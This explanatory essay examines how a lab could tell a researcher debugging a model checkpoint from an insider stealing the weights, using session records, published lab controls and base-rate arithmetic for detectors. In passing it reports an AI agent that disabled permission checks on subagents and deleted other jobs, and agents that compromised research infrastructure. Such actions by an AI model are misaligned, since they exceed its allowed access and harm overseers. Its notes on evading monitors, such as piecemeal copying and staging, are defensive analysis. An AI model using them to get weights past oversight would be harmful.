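# Telling checkpoint debugging from weight theft in researcher session records

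## One session record with two possible explanations

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's output is useful. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the safeguards its developer put around it. Weight exfiltration is the theft of a model by moving its weights, without permission, to a place the developer does not control.

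Researchers at AI labs open, copy and convert model checkpoints every day. An insider who used their legitimate access to steal one would leave many of the same traces as a colleague fixing a bug. A lab therefore needs to know how reliably it can tell the two apart from those traces.

### Checkpoints, tensors and records

Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips that sometimes fail, so the training software periodically saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the weights and often the extra data needed to resume training, mainly running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. At the common two bytes per weight, the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint that includes the extra data is several times that size.

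Tensors are the arrays of numbers inside a model. They belong to layers, which process an input one after another. To find out what has gone wrong, a researcher will often make a tensor dump, which is a file of some of these tensors to inspect. The dump may hold weights or activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input.

Researchers do most of this work in a terminal, where they type commands, or in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The session record is the stored trace of their commands, file operations and transfers. A lab may have to assemble it from several systems, such as terminal history, storage logs and network logs.

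### An evening's debugging

Suppose a lab is training a 70-billion-parameter model (a parameter is, for present purposes, the same thing as a weight). One afternoon, at step 41,000, the model's measured error suddenly jumps. That evening a researcher on the team logs in, and the session record shows the following:

1. At 19:12 she loads the checkpoint from step 40,500, the last one before the jump.
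2. At 19:40 she writes layers 31 to 34, out of 80, to separate files. They come to about 7 gigabytes.
3. At 20:25 she converts the whole checkpoint from the training software's format to one that common model-running software can read. The output is 140 gigabytes.
4. At 21:05 she copies the converted model to a different storage area, outside the training cluster but still in the company's cloud account.
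5. At 22:30 she deletes the layer files and her working copy of the converted model.

The session is invented, but everything in it is ordinary. Debugging of this kind and theft both start with loading a checkpoint, so the first entry alone does almost nothing to tell them apart. The choice of checkpoint helps slightly more, but only if the reader knows that the fault happened at step 41,000. Step 40,500 is a natural place to look for the cause of that fault, whereas a thief would normally prefer the most finished version of the model.

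The layer dump also has an innocent explanation. When training goes wrong, the cause is often a few values that have grown extremely large, and a researcher would dump layers to find out which ones contain them. Alternatively, she may be stealing the model in pieces too small to trigger an alarm. Four layers are useless to a thief on their own, but twenty evenings like this one would cover all eighty.

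Training software tends to split a checkpoint across many files, laid out to suit the machines that wrote them. The researcher needs the simpler format to run the model and find out whether the fault affects its answers. A thief would also need that format to run the model. The conversion drops the running averages, which matter only for further training, so the result is smaller and contains only the part worth stealing. The new file also has a different name and contents, so a rule for detecting the original file will miss it.

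The researcher may have made the copy because the machines that run evaluations read from that other storage area, or because the training cluster's disks are nearly full. The alternative is staging, in which a thief first moves the weights to somewhere with weaker controls and takes them out later. No exfiltration has happened by 22:30, because the company owns both storage areas. If a theft follows, it may come days later from another machine, and so appear in a different record or in none.

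The researcher may have deleted the 140 gigabytes of leftover files as a courtesy to colleagues who share the disk. Someone covering their tracks would also delete them, although that would not remove the log entries that the company keeps on a separate system.

The two stories match so closely because both an honest researcher who wants to test the model elsewhere and a thief who wants to run it there need a complete, readable copy in the new location. Most of the steps follow from that need, whatever the motive.

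### Action, permission and purpose

An investigator reading this record needs to find out what the researcher did, whether the rules permitted it, and why she did it. The record is good evidence of her actions, partial evidence of whether they were permitted, and poor evidence of her motive.

Even establishing what was done requires a log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about a document from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a case where there was none. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out from the damage. It believes the agent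 meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but without a monitoring record of what the agent did, it cannot check what the agent intended.

Permission is recorded separately from the session record, in access lists, project clearances and approvals. Labs have been tightening these controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* relays a Financial Times account of "information tenting" at OpenAI, where staff can reach only the projects for which they hold a specific clearance. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems and that each person ask a coworker for time-limited access, with a business justification.

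The researcher in the example would get through both, because she has clearance for the project and "debugging the error jump at step 41,000" is a strong justification. It is less clear whether she may also put a converted copy in that storage area. Access rules mostly cover who can open a file, and there may be no rule about what she does with a copy afterwards.

The record doesn't show the researcher's purpose, so an investigator has to infer it from other facts, such as whether there was a real fault, whether she was assigned to it, whether an evaluation job read the converted copy that night, and whether she told her colleagues what she found. If all of these are true, debugging is much more likely, but they don't prove it, because a patient thief can wait for a real fault and volunteer to fix it.

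An insider can steal weights without breaking any access rule, so a system that looks only for unauthorized access will miss the theft. The remaining evidence is how well the insider's actions fit the work that supposedly required them.

### What the labs have said about insiders

Labs guard weights partly because a rival could use them and partly because a stolen model comes without its safeguards. When Anthropic activated a stricter tier of protection called ASL-3 in May 2025, it described weights as "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability".

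*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, is the standard reference on the subject. It describes 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could manage each one, and sets out five levels of security in response. RAND's newsletter on the study highlighted measures that labs could take at once, including insider threat programmes, exercises in which outsiders play the attacker, and a cut in the number of people with access to weights. Cutting access reduces the problem, but whoever debugs the training run still needs access.

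Public concern about insiders has since grown. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Such a device would not show up in a session record. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' calls for tighter controls on what employees can access. By late November labs were hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

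In a footnote to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its ASL-3 protections cover unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones, because stopping those would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that handle weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes the researcher in the invented session and presumably anyone else who debugs checkpoints for a living. According to ai.rud.is, the August report keeps the exclusion and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against sophisticated insiders.

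The February report also lists ten controls on weights, and it is instructive to run the session through them. Five establish that the request comes from a real employee on an approved machine:

- hardware security keys
- device authorisation
- a list of permitted software
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- a block on requests from unapproved network locations

The researcher passes all five whether she intends to debug the checkpoint or steal the weights. A sixth, network separation, mainly hinders an intruder who has broken into a less sensitive system.

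The other four apply to her more directly. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights. Storage rules stop anyone writing weights to cloud locations outside the company's perimeter, so the 21:05 copy could only have gone somewhere the company controls. Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow down bulk transfers, though Anthropic has multi-terabyte weights in mind and 140 gigabytes would get out much faster. The last, central logging with automated anomaly detection, is the only one of the ten specifically meant to detect odd behaviour, and the report does not explain what counts as odd.

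Anthropic publishes far more about how it monitors its AI agents. In February an automated supervisor was checking at least a tenth of the code edits and terminal commands that Claude's coding tool made for more than 90% of employees. It raised around 10,000 flags a week for review. After further automated filtering, a human researcher read about 20 transcripts. In one early test the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. These figures describe misbehaving software, and the report gives no equivalent figures for a person copying checkpoints.

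Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The public text gives no error rates.

OpenAI has said less. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three sentences on insider threats, which cover screening and training of staff, internal monitoring for anomalous activity, and restricted outgoing connections for running models. A separate entry on weights adds multi-party approval and detailed logging. OpenAI also mentions a dedicated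 insider-risk programme in a statement on cyber resilience, but does not describe it. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response*, is slightly more specific. The engineer will write, measure and tune detection rules, and supply evidence to investigations alongside HR and Legal.

Little is public about how labs detect insiders. None of these documents lists the signals that raise a flag on a researcher, or estimates how many thefts the detectors would catch and how many innocent people they would flag. Labs have a decent reason to withhold this, since a thief could use a list of signals to avoid detection. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. But the secrecy also means that nobody outside the labs can check whether the detectors work.

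### Evidence from other kinds of theft

Because so little evidence is available from the labs, it has to come from cases where people took documents, source code or ordinary industrial trade secrets. The central problem in those cases is also that someone with legitimate access copies something valuable and the employer has to work out why. The circumstances differ, but not always in ways that make the defender's job harder.

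Model weights are hard to memorize, so a thief normally has to move a very large file, which gives the defender something to look for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind AI systems, which is scattered across code, documents, messages and people. Some of that know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and trade-secret cases include leaks like these, in which nobody moved a file.

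How much the transfer's size helps depends on where the defender measures it. In an office where a typical document is a megabyte, 140 gigabytes is equivalent to 140,000 documents, and a detector built on office data would flag it instantly. Inside a research cluster, a transfer that size may be routine. Size could be a strong signal at the company's outer boundary but nearly useless between two internal storage areas, so a result from an office network is weak evidence about the 21:05 copy.

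Automation also makes it harder to tell which actions the researcher chose to take. Studies of office workers can treat a login at three in the morning as a person's choice. On a cluster, though, a scheduler starts jobs whenever machines come free, scripts copy files by the thousand, and agents act under an employee's account. An entry under the researcher's name may record something she never typed, and a thief could hide a transfer inside a script that looks like all the others.

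The most awkward difference may be that research work keeps changing. Many detectors rely on a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for a person, a peer group or a project, and flag departures from it. This suits a payroll clerk, whose work is much the same each month. In research, new faults and new ideas call for files and commands that nobody on the team used the month before. The researcher in the example had probably never dumped layers 31 to 34 before, so a baseline would mark the dump as unusual whether she was debugging or stealing.

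## How often and how much ordinary research copies

Whether the researcher's evening looks suspicious depends on how much copying ordinary work at a lab involves. The most useful figure would be how often one researcher converts or moves a checkpoint by hand, but no lab seems to have published it. Several companies have published measurements of whole training clusters, mostly in papers about faster storage or recovery from hardware faults. These measurements give a fair idea of how much innocent copying a detector has to avoid flagging.

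At least seven kinds of routine work save, load or copy a model's state:

- recovery, in which a training job reloads its last checkpoint after a machine fails
- evaluation, in which test jobs load intermediate checkpoints to see how training is going
- resharding, which splits a checkpoint differently so that it fits another number of GPUs (the chips that do the training)
- format conversion, as at 20:25 in the example
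- fine-tuning, in which a team takes an existing checkpoint and trains it further for some purpose
- interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally and saves a great many activations
- backups

### Sizes for a 70-billion-parameter model

At two bytes per weight, the researcher's converted model takes up 140 gigabytes. A checkpoint that can resume training is six or seven times as large. Many of the adjustments in training are too small to register in a two-byte number, so the software keeps a more precise four-byte copy of every weight. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages per weight, which take another eight bytes. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes, the figure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for a model of this size. Software that also saves the two-byte copy needs 14 bytes per weight, or 980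 gigabytes.

Figures from other sources fall within this range. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, uses 912 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint in its storage test, or about 13 bytes per weight. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured 1,295 gigabytes for a 102-billion-parameter model in a real training run, or 12.7 bytes per weight. The weights, which are the part worth stealing, are therefore much smaller than each checkpoint a training job saves.

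Activations can be larger still. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each vector holds 8,192 numbers, a common shape at this size. Saving one vector per layer at two bytes per number then takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. Dividing 140 gigabytes by that gives roughly 107,000 tokens, which is about as much text as a novel. So a researcher who runs one novel through the model and keeps these activations has written as much data as the model itself contains.

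Interpretability researchers use far more text than that. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into parts a person might be able to interpret. Its developers trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (roughly 22 million gigabytes). For 4 billion tokens, the activations from a single layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 66 terabytes, some 470 times the size of its weights.

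The successor project was bigger, storing about 110 petabytes of data according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The announcement doesn't break that figure down, so activations may not account for all of it. The project's largest model has 27 billion parameters, which would take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the stored data was about two million times the size of a copy of that model.

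### Saving, breaking and reloading

Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, took its measurements on a 504-GPU cluster where Upstage was training a model called Solar Open. The cluster saved 523 checkpoints over 55 days, and for most of that period it saved one about every two and a quarter hours, day and night. At 1,295 gigabytes each, the checkpoints total about 677 terabytes, but stored data grew by only about 510 terabytes, so roughly 170 terabytes of files, presumably old checkpoints, must have been removed. The researcher's clean-up at 22:30 is unremarkable by comparison.

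Other runs save checkpoints more often. VAST Data's *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training* describes an 800-billion-parameter run that sent one to shared storage every 40 minutes. Lockwood (2025), who works for the same storage company, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs, an average of over 2,000 per job.

The failures that checkpoints guard against are frequent. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day, during the 54 days in which it trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer figure from Meta of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. That is about nine a day for the whole job, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper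 puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes.

In conventional training, each of these failures sends the whole job back to its last checkpoint. Meta's new design restarts only the affected group of machines, which fetch the model's current state directly from GPUs that are still running. Large copies of model state then routinely cross the network without anyone opening a checkpoint file, so a log of file access would not show them.

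Software handles many of the restarts, at any hour. On Lablup's cluster, it retried jobs about 11 minutes after a failure, and one job failed 30 times in a row. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, describes developers taking turns on call and restarting jobs by hand at night. Someone who loaded a checkpoint there at three in the morning may have been on call. When the model's error suddenly jumped and stayed high, the laboratory would go back to an earlier, healthy checkpoint, much as the researcher did when she loaded step 40,500.

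The closest published match to her layer dump comes from Salpekar and colleagues. Numerical faults, in which hardware keeps running but produces wrong results, caused 37 interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced them to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case they traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly risen by more than ten million. The team also ran the same training steps on different machines and compared the resulting checkpoints, because any machine whose checkpoint differed from the rest was probably faulty.

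An honest engineer may therefore have good reason to examine a model layer by layer, or to make several copies of the same checkpoint. But these faults made up only 5.5% of the interruptions on that job, so engineers need to inspect tensors by hand far less often than they need to reload a checkpoint after a crash.

### Evaluation and resharding

Evaluation produces many more loads. On one of the Shanghai clusters it accounted for 92.9% of all jobs but only 0.8% of the computing time, so a chart of GPU use would barely show it. The laboratory tested every checkpoint from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on around 60 sets of questions. At first, each set ran as a separate job that fetched the model from remote storage, so one checkpoint could generate about 60 reads.

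The engineers later switched to a system that copied the model once into each machine's shared memory, ran the tests from there and then deleted the files. The number of reads fell although the research had not changed, and every evaluation now included a local copy and a deletion.

Resharding leaves a trail that looks even more like the researcher's. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, counted how often it happened over six months on the AI platform of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company:

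| Reason for resharding | Times in six months |
|---|---:|
| Running evaluations | 19,844 |
| Moving a model to another training stage | 13,080 |
| Resuming pretraining | 1,870 |

That is about 190 a day. Under ByteDance's older method, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy to storage. This took about ten minutes on average for an evaluation. The entries at 20:25 and 21:05 follow much the same sequence.

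ByteDance built its new system so that nobody needs to make a converted copy of a checkpoint before loading it. The system rearranges the checkpoint during loading instead. The engineers wanted to save time, but the change also helps security. If honest work no longer requires converted copies, the few that people still make will stand out more. The amount of innocent copying at a lab therefore depends partly on its software.

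These counts are an imperfect comparison for the session in the example. The Shanghai data are from 2023, and ByteDance's platform also trains image and video models, many of them presumably small. More importantly, both studies count jobs across a whole platform, and scheduled software starts most of those jobs, whereas a named person types the commands in the example.

A lab should be able to filter out much of the scheduled copying. In a later talk, Lockwood described identifying 931 training jobs on 22 clusters from storage measurements alone, by looking for bursts of writing at a steady interval. Copies made by hand aren't that regular. Removing the regular traffic would leave far fewer copies to review, though they would include debugging as well as theft, since both happen at irregular times.

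The Shanghai study suggests that the number of debugging tasks to investigate might be small. It covered 32,500 tasks run on one cluster over six months and classed 1.7% of them as debugging, which is about 550 tasks, or three a day. Not all of them will have involved copying a checkpoint, and a frontier lab in 2026 is far larger and busier. Still, people could investigate three tasks a day, but not every checkpoint read on the cluster.

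### Agents that run experiments

AI agents now add to this volume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has the most detailed figures from inside a lab. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday. That is nearly 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person.

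Activity at night is weaker evidence of theft than it used to be, because an agent that started in the afternoon could easily still be converting checkpoints at two in the morning.

Agents also increase the number of entries. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown. Agents were doing noticeably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, both of which often involve opening checkpoints. They can also do this work quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineer who gave Claude some text for context and access to the cluster during a live incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs and found the cause in about two hours, where a person would normally have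 needed two or three days. A monitor would see days' worth of legitimate troubleshooting within a few hours.

AI use is also very uneven. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices it charges customers, and those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000. An alarm set at several times the typical level of activity would repeatedly flag the heaviest users of agents, who may just be the most enthusiastic.

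Attribution gets harder because agents start other agents. OpenAI tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the subagents that their agents launch. If they all work under one employee's account, their commands will be interleaved in the record. To find out who decided to make the 21:05 copy, an investigator would need to know which agent made it, which agent or person started that agent, and what the original instruction was. Possibly no person wanted the copy. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

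Researchers used to take their problems to colleagues, which left independent signs that a fault was real and that someone was working on it. Labs may be losing this evidence without noticing. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of its main internal technical-support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The researcher in the example might now sort out the error jump with an agent and tell nobody. If the lab keeps her conversation with the agent, it could replace some of the lost evidence, but it would be her own account of what she was doing, not a colleague's.

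### Size, count, file type and destination

File size alone would be a poor way to pick out the theft. An alarm for anything above 140 gigabytes would go off at every full save and at many activation dumps. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because training software splits checkpoints into smaller pieces that could also set it off. In the tests in *DataStates-LLM* (2026), each GPU's piece was between 10 and 15 gigabytes. MLCommons spreads its 912-gigabyte checkpoint over 64 processes, or about 14 gigabytes each. Some systems save only what has changed since the last checkpoint, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts those files at 5 to 20 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researcher's 7-gigabyte layer dump falls within that range.

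Adding up everything a person writes over a month would include a copy split into smaller pieces. But an interpretability researcher's monthly total could be hundreds of times the size of the model, so an extra 140 gigabytes would not stand out. It would not stand out in storage network traffic either. Lablup's cluster wrote about 40 gigabytes a second on average while saving a checkpoint, so the 21:05 copy was equivalent to three and a half seconds of an ordinary save. Weights can also be shrunk before a transfer, so a limit set at the full file size can miss them.

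Counting copies fails to identify theft because a thief needs only one copy. The accounts with the highest counts will mostly belong to evaluation systems and to people who run many agents. Normal counts can also change quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. A detector trained on the earlier pattern would have flagged many people's behavior as unusual that week.

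A rule based on file type would look for weights in the converted format, but people who run evaluations need that format as much as a thief does. ByteDance's platform had several training frameworks in heavy use, each with its own file format, and staff had to move models between them. Even a perfect classifier that recognised weights under any name and in any format would flag every one of those conversions, along with the start of every fine-tuning job. It would be useful for finding all the copies of a model, but it could not identify which one was stolen.

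The copy's internal destination does little to distinguish theft from debugging. The researcher moved her copy out of the training cluster, but most checkpoints in ordinary use leave it too. Evaluation often runs on different machines from training, sometimes in another data centre, because it needs different hardware and scheduling. Of the reshardings that Wan and colleagues counted, about 95% were for evaluation or another stage of training, and 5% were to resume a pretraining run.

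A narrower rule would flag only copies in places that no evaluation or fine-tuning job reads from. It would clear the 21:05 copy if a test job read it that night, and would give the lab a reason to ask about it if none did. This is probably the best of the simple rules, but it is less reliable in cases like the researcher's. On ByteDance's platform, staff could keep checkpoints wherever suited the job, and for debugging that could mean a local disk that no scheduled job would read.

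## Why most flags are false when theft is rare

Suppose a lab adopts and refines a rule of this kind, and in tests it flags 90% of simulated thefts and only 1% of innocent sessions. If theft is very rare, more than 99.9% of the flags could still fall on sessions in which people were just doing their jobs. Even so, a security team would probably be pleased with the test results, and a manager who saw a researcher's name on the list of flags would probably think the worst.

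### From error rates to precision

Testers measure a detector on sessions they already know to be thefts or innocent. The detection rate is the share of thefts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags. Someone reviewing a flagged session needs to know how likely it is to be theft. That probability is the detector's precision, and it depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are thefts.

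Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects these quantities. Call the base rate p, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Real flags then make up p × d of all sessions. False flags come from the innocent sessions, which are 1 − p of the total, so they make up (1 − p) × f. Precision is the real flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

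A lab with 1,000 researchers who each work two sessions a day would have about 500,000 sessions a year. If five of them are thefts, the detector flags 4.5 of the five on average. It also flags 1% of the other 499,995, or about 5,000 innocent sessions. Its precision is 4.5 divided by 5,004.5, or 0.09%, so about one flag in 1,100 is a theft.

Catching more of the thefts barely improves precision, which would be 0.1% even if the detector flagged all five. For half the flags to be real, the detector could raise only 4.5 false ones a year, a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million.

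A rate that low may be achievable. The technology news site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is roughly 10 to 100 alerts per million sessions, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees reported separately. But these alerts concern misbehaving agents rather than theft by people, and nothing triggered the highest severity level, so the figures don't show how often the monitor would catch a serious case.

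### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, brought this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two, or one in 50,000, are intrusions.

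He then worked out the precision of detectors with different error rates:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold rise in false alarms makes the detector almost useless. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and that designers should judge that rate against the number of intrusions they expect rather than the number of innocent events.

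*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's longer version from the following year, compared this standard with published test results. A few detectors came close to it. Others, including all those that looked for unusual behaviour, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson cautioned that his volumes were assumptions, and that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

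He also thought that people would stop responding to alarms well before they ran out of time to investigate them. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Security teams now face far worse odds than that. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports measurements that Yang and colleagues made at a real security operations centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were successful attacks. Another 27% were failed attacks. In 49% of cases, the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to match, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

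That last group most resembles the checkpoint problem. Even a rule that recognised weights perfectly would flag a copy made to test a bug fix.

Axelsson's arithmetic also applies to the sessions that raise no alarm. In the 500,000-session example, the detector leaves about 495,000 sessions unflagged, and these contain half a theft on average, so any one of them is almost certainly innocent. But high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a detector can find theft, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99,999 sessions in every 100,000.

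Other summary scores can hide the same weakness. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of language models on simulated insider threats, gave two models the same verdict score of 0.80. One had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while the other's rate was 81.3% and it escalated forty-one.

### Counting people instead of sessions

A lab could count people instead. Suppose one of the 1,000 researchers committed all five thefts, and over a year the detector flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff. On average it flags 0.9 thieves and about 10 innocent people, so its precision is about 8%. That is about ninety times the earlier precision, though the thefts are the same and the error rates appear the same.

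A false-positive rate per session can produce a much higher rate per person over a year. An innocent researcher who works 500 sessions a year, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, will average five false flags a year. If the flags fall at random, fewer than one innocent researcher in a hundred will get through the year without any. To flag only 1% of innocent researchers a year, the detector could flag only about 2 innocent sessions in 100,000. A claimed "1% false-positive rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it means 1% of sessions, of people per year, or of something else.

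In practice, false flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who run the most agents. Fewer innocent people are flagged than if flags fell at random, but the burden on those flagged repeatedly is much greater. Agents can also increase the number of false flags by adding sessions. If every subagent's work counts as a session, a lab could see ten times as many false flags a year with the same number of thieves.

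The unit also affects whether a theft is visible. Axelsson called the question of how much data a detector must examine before anyone can say it missed an intrusion the "unit of analysis" problem. A thief who takes a few layers a night commits no complete theft in any one session, but counting by person groups those nights together. This can also help a mediocre detector, since one that catches only 20% of theft sessions has a 67% chance of flagging at least one out of five if its misses are independent. But a person's combined sessions also contain more innocent oddities, so the false-positive rate rises too.

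### How rare theft might be

One thief per 1,000 researchers a year is a guess, and precision depends heavily on it. With the same error rates per person, precision would be 48% if one researcher in 100 were stealing and 0.09% if one in 100,000 were.

No lab has published a figure for weight theft, so the best available numbers come from other kinds of misconduct. Google dismissed 36 people over security issues in 2020, according to a document described in Motherboard's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. Motherboard's source said the number was 26 in 2019 and 18 in 2018. CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* estimates Google's workforce at 100,000, which makes the 2020 rate about one in 2,800.

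These figures count dismissals rather than thefts. In 2020, 86% of the security allegations against Google staff included mishandling confidential information, for example by sending internal material to outsiders. Another 10% concerned misuse of systems, such as looking up users' data. The dismissal counts therefore probably overstate how often people steal something as valuable as a model. They probably also understate how often people break the rules, because they leave out anyone who wasn't caught and anyone who received only a warning or training.

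The IRS, the US tax agency, investigates staff who deliberately look at tax records without a work reason. According to GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency closed 1,694 such cases over ten years and confirmed 462 of them. The Washington Times (2024) reports that 91,356 employees and contractors had access to taxpayer data in 2023. That suggests a confirmed rate of about one in 2,000 people a year, although GAO's cases exclude contractors. The offence includes looking up a relative or a celebrity, which is very different from industrial espionage.

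Serious espionage appears to be much rarer. The US National Research Council noted in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. That is a rate per career, so the annual rate would be lower still. For a proper estimate, the council suggested adding the known spies, those caught but kept secret, and a guess at those never caught, then dividing by the number of people with access to critical information. For model weights, court cases supply a few known thefts, but labs haven't published how many people have access.

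A frontier lab could well face a greater insider threat than the FBI, because its model weights are worth a great deal of money, states want them, and a thief needs only one copy. Still, the assumed theft rate of one in 1,000 researchers a year seems fairly pessimistic, since it is higher than the rates at Google and the IRS, which count much milder offences. At Google's 2020 rate, the detector's precision would fall from 8% to 3%.

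### The same test on a list of suspects

The National Research Council used the same base rate as the example, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than it thought likely in the field. The Council calculated that if examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it to fail only 39 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies would pass.

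Polygraphs look far better in criminal investigations, where investigators already have a reason to suspect everyone they test. In another of the National Research Council's examples, half the suspects are guilty, and 81% of those who fail the test are guilty. When the same test is used on a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, the share of those failing who are guilty drops to 0.4%.

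This may help explain the high precision reported for some commercial products. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% for 1,088 alerts graded by customers in 208 organisations. Of the alerts that reviewers examined, 83.7% filled in a missing stage of an attack, so the tool seems to operate largely where there are already signs of one. Customers also graded only a small and uneven selection of alerts. The result shows that high precision is possible in security work, but a lab can't expect it from a detector that monitors every researcher all year.

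A lab could use the same effect by starting from a specific event, such as a rival releasing a model suspiciously similar to one of the lab's checkpoints. Investigators would then look only at people who had handled that checkpoint, and each odd entry in their records would be stronger evidence of theft.

### Likelihood ratios

Odds make it easier to see what each piece of evidence contributes. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in theft than in innocent work. For the first detector it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

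odds of theft after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of theft start at 1 to 100,000. A flag raises them to 90 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,100, which matches the earlier result.

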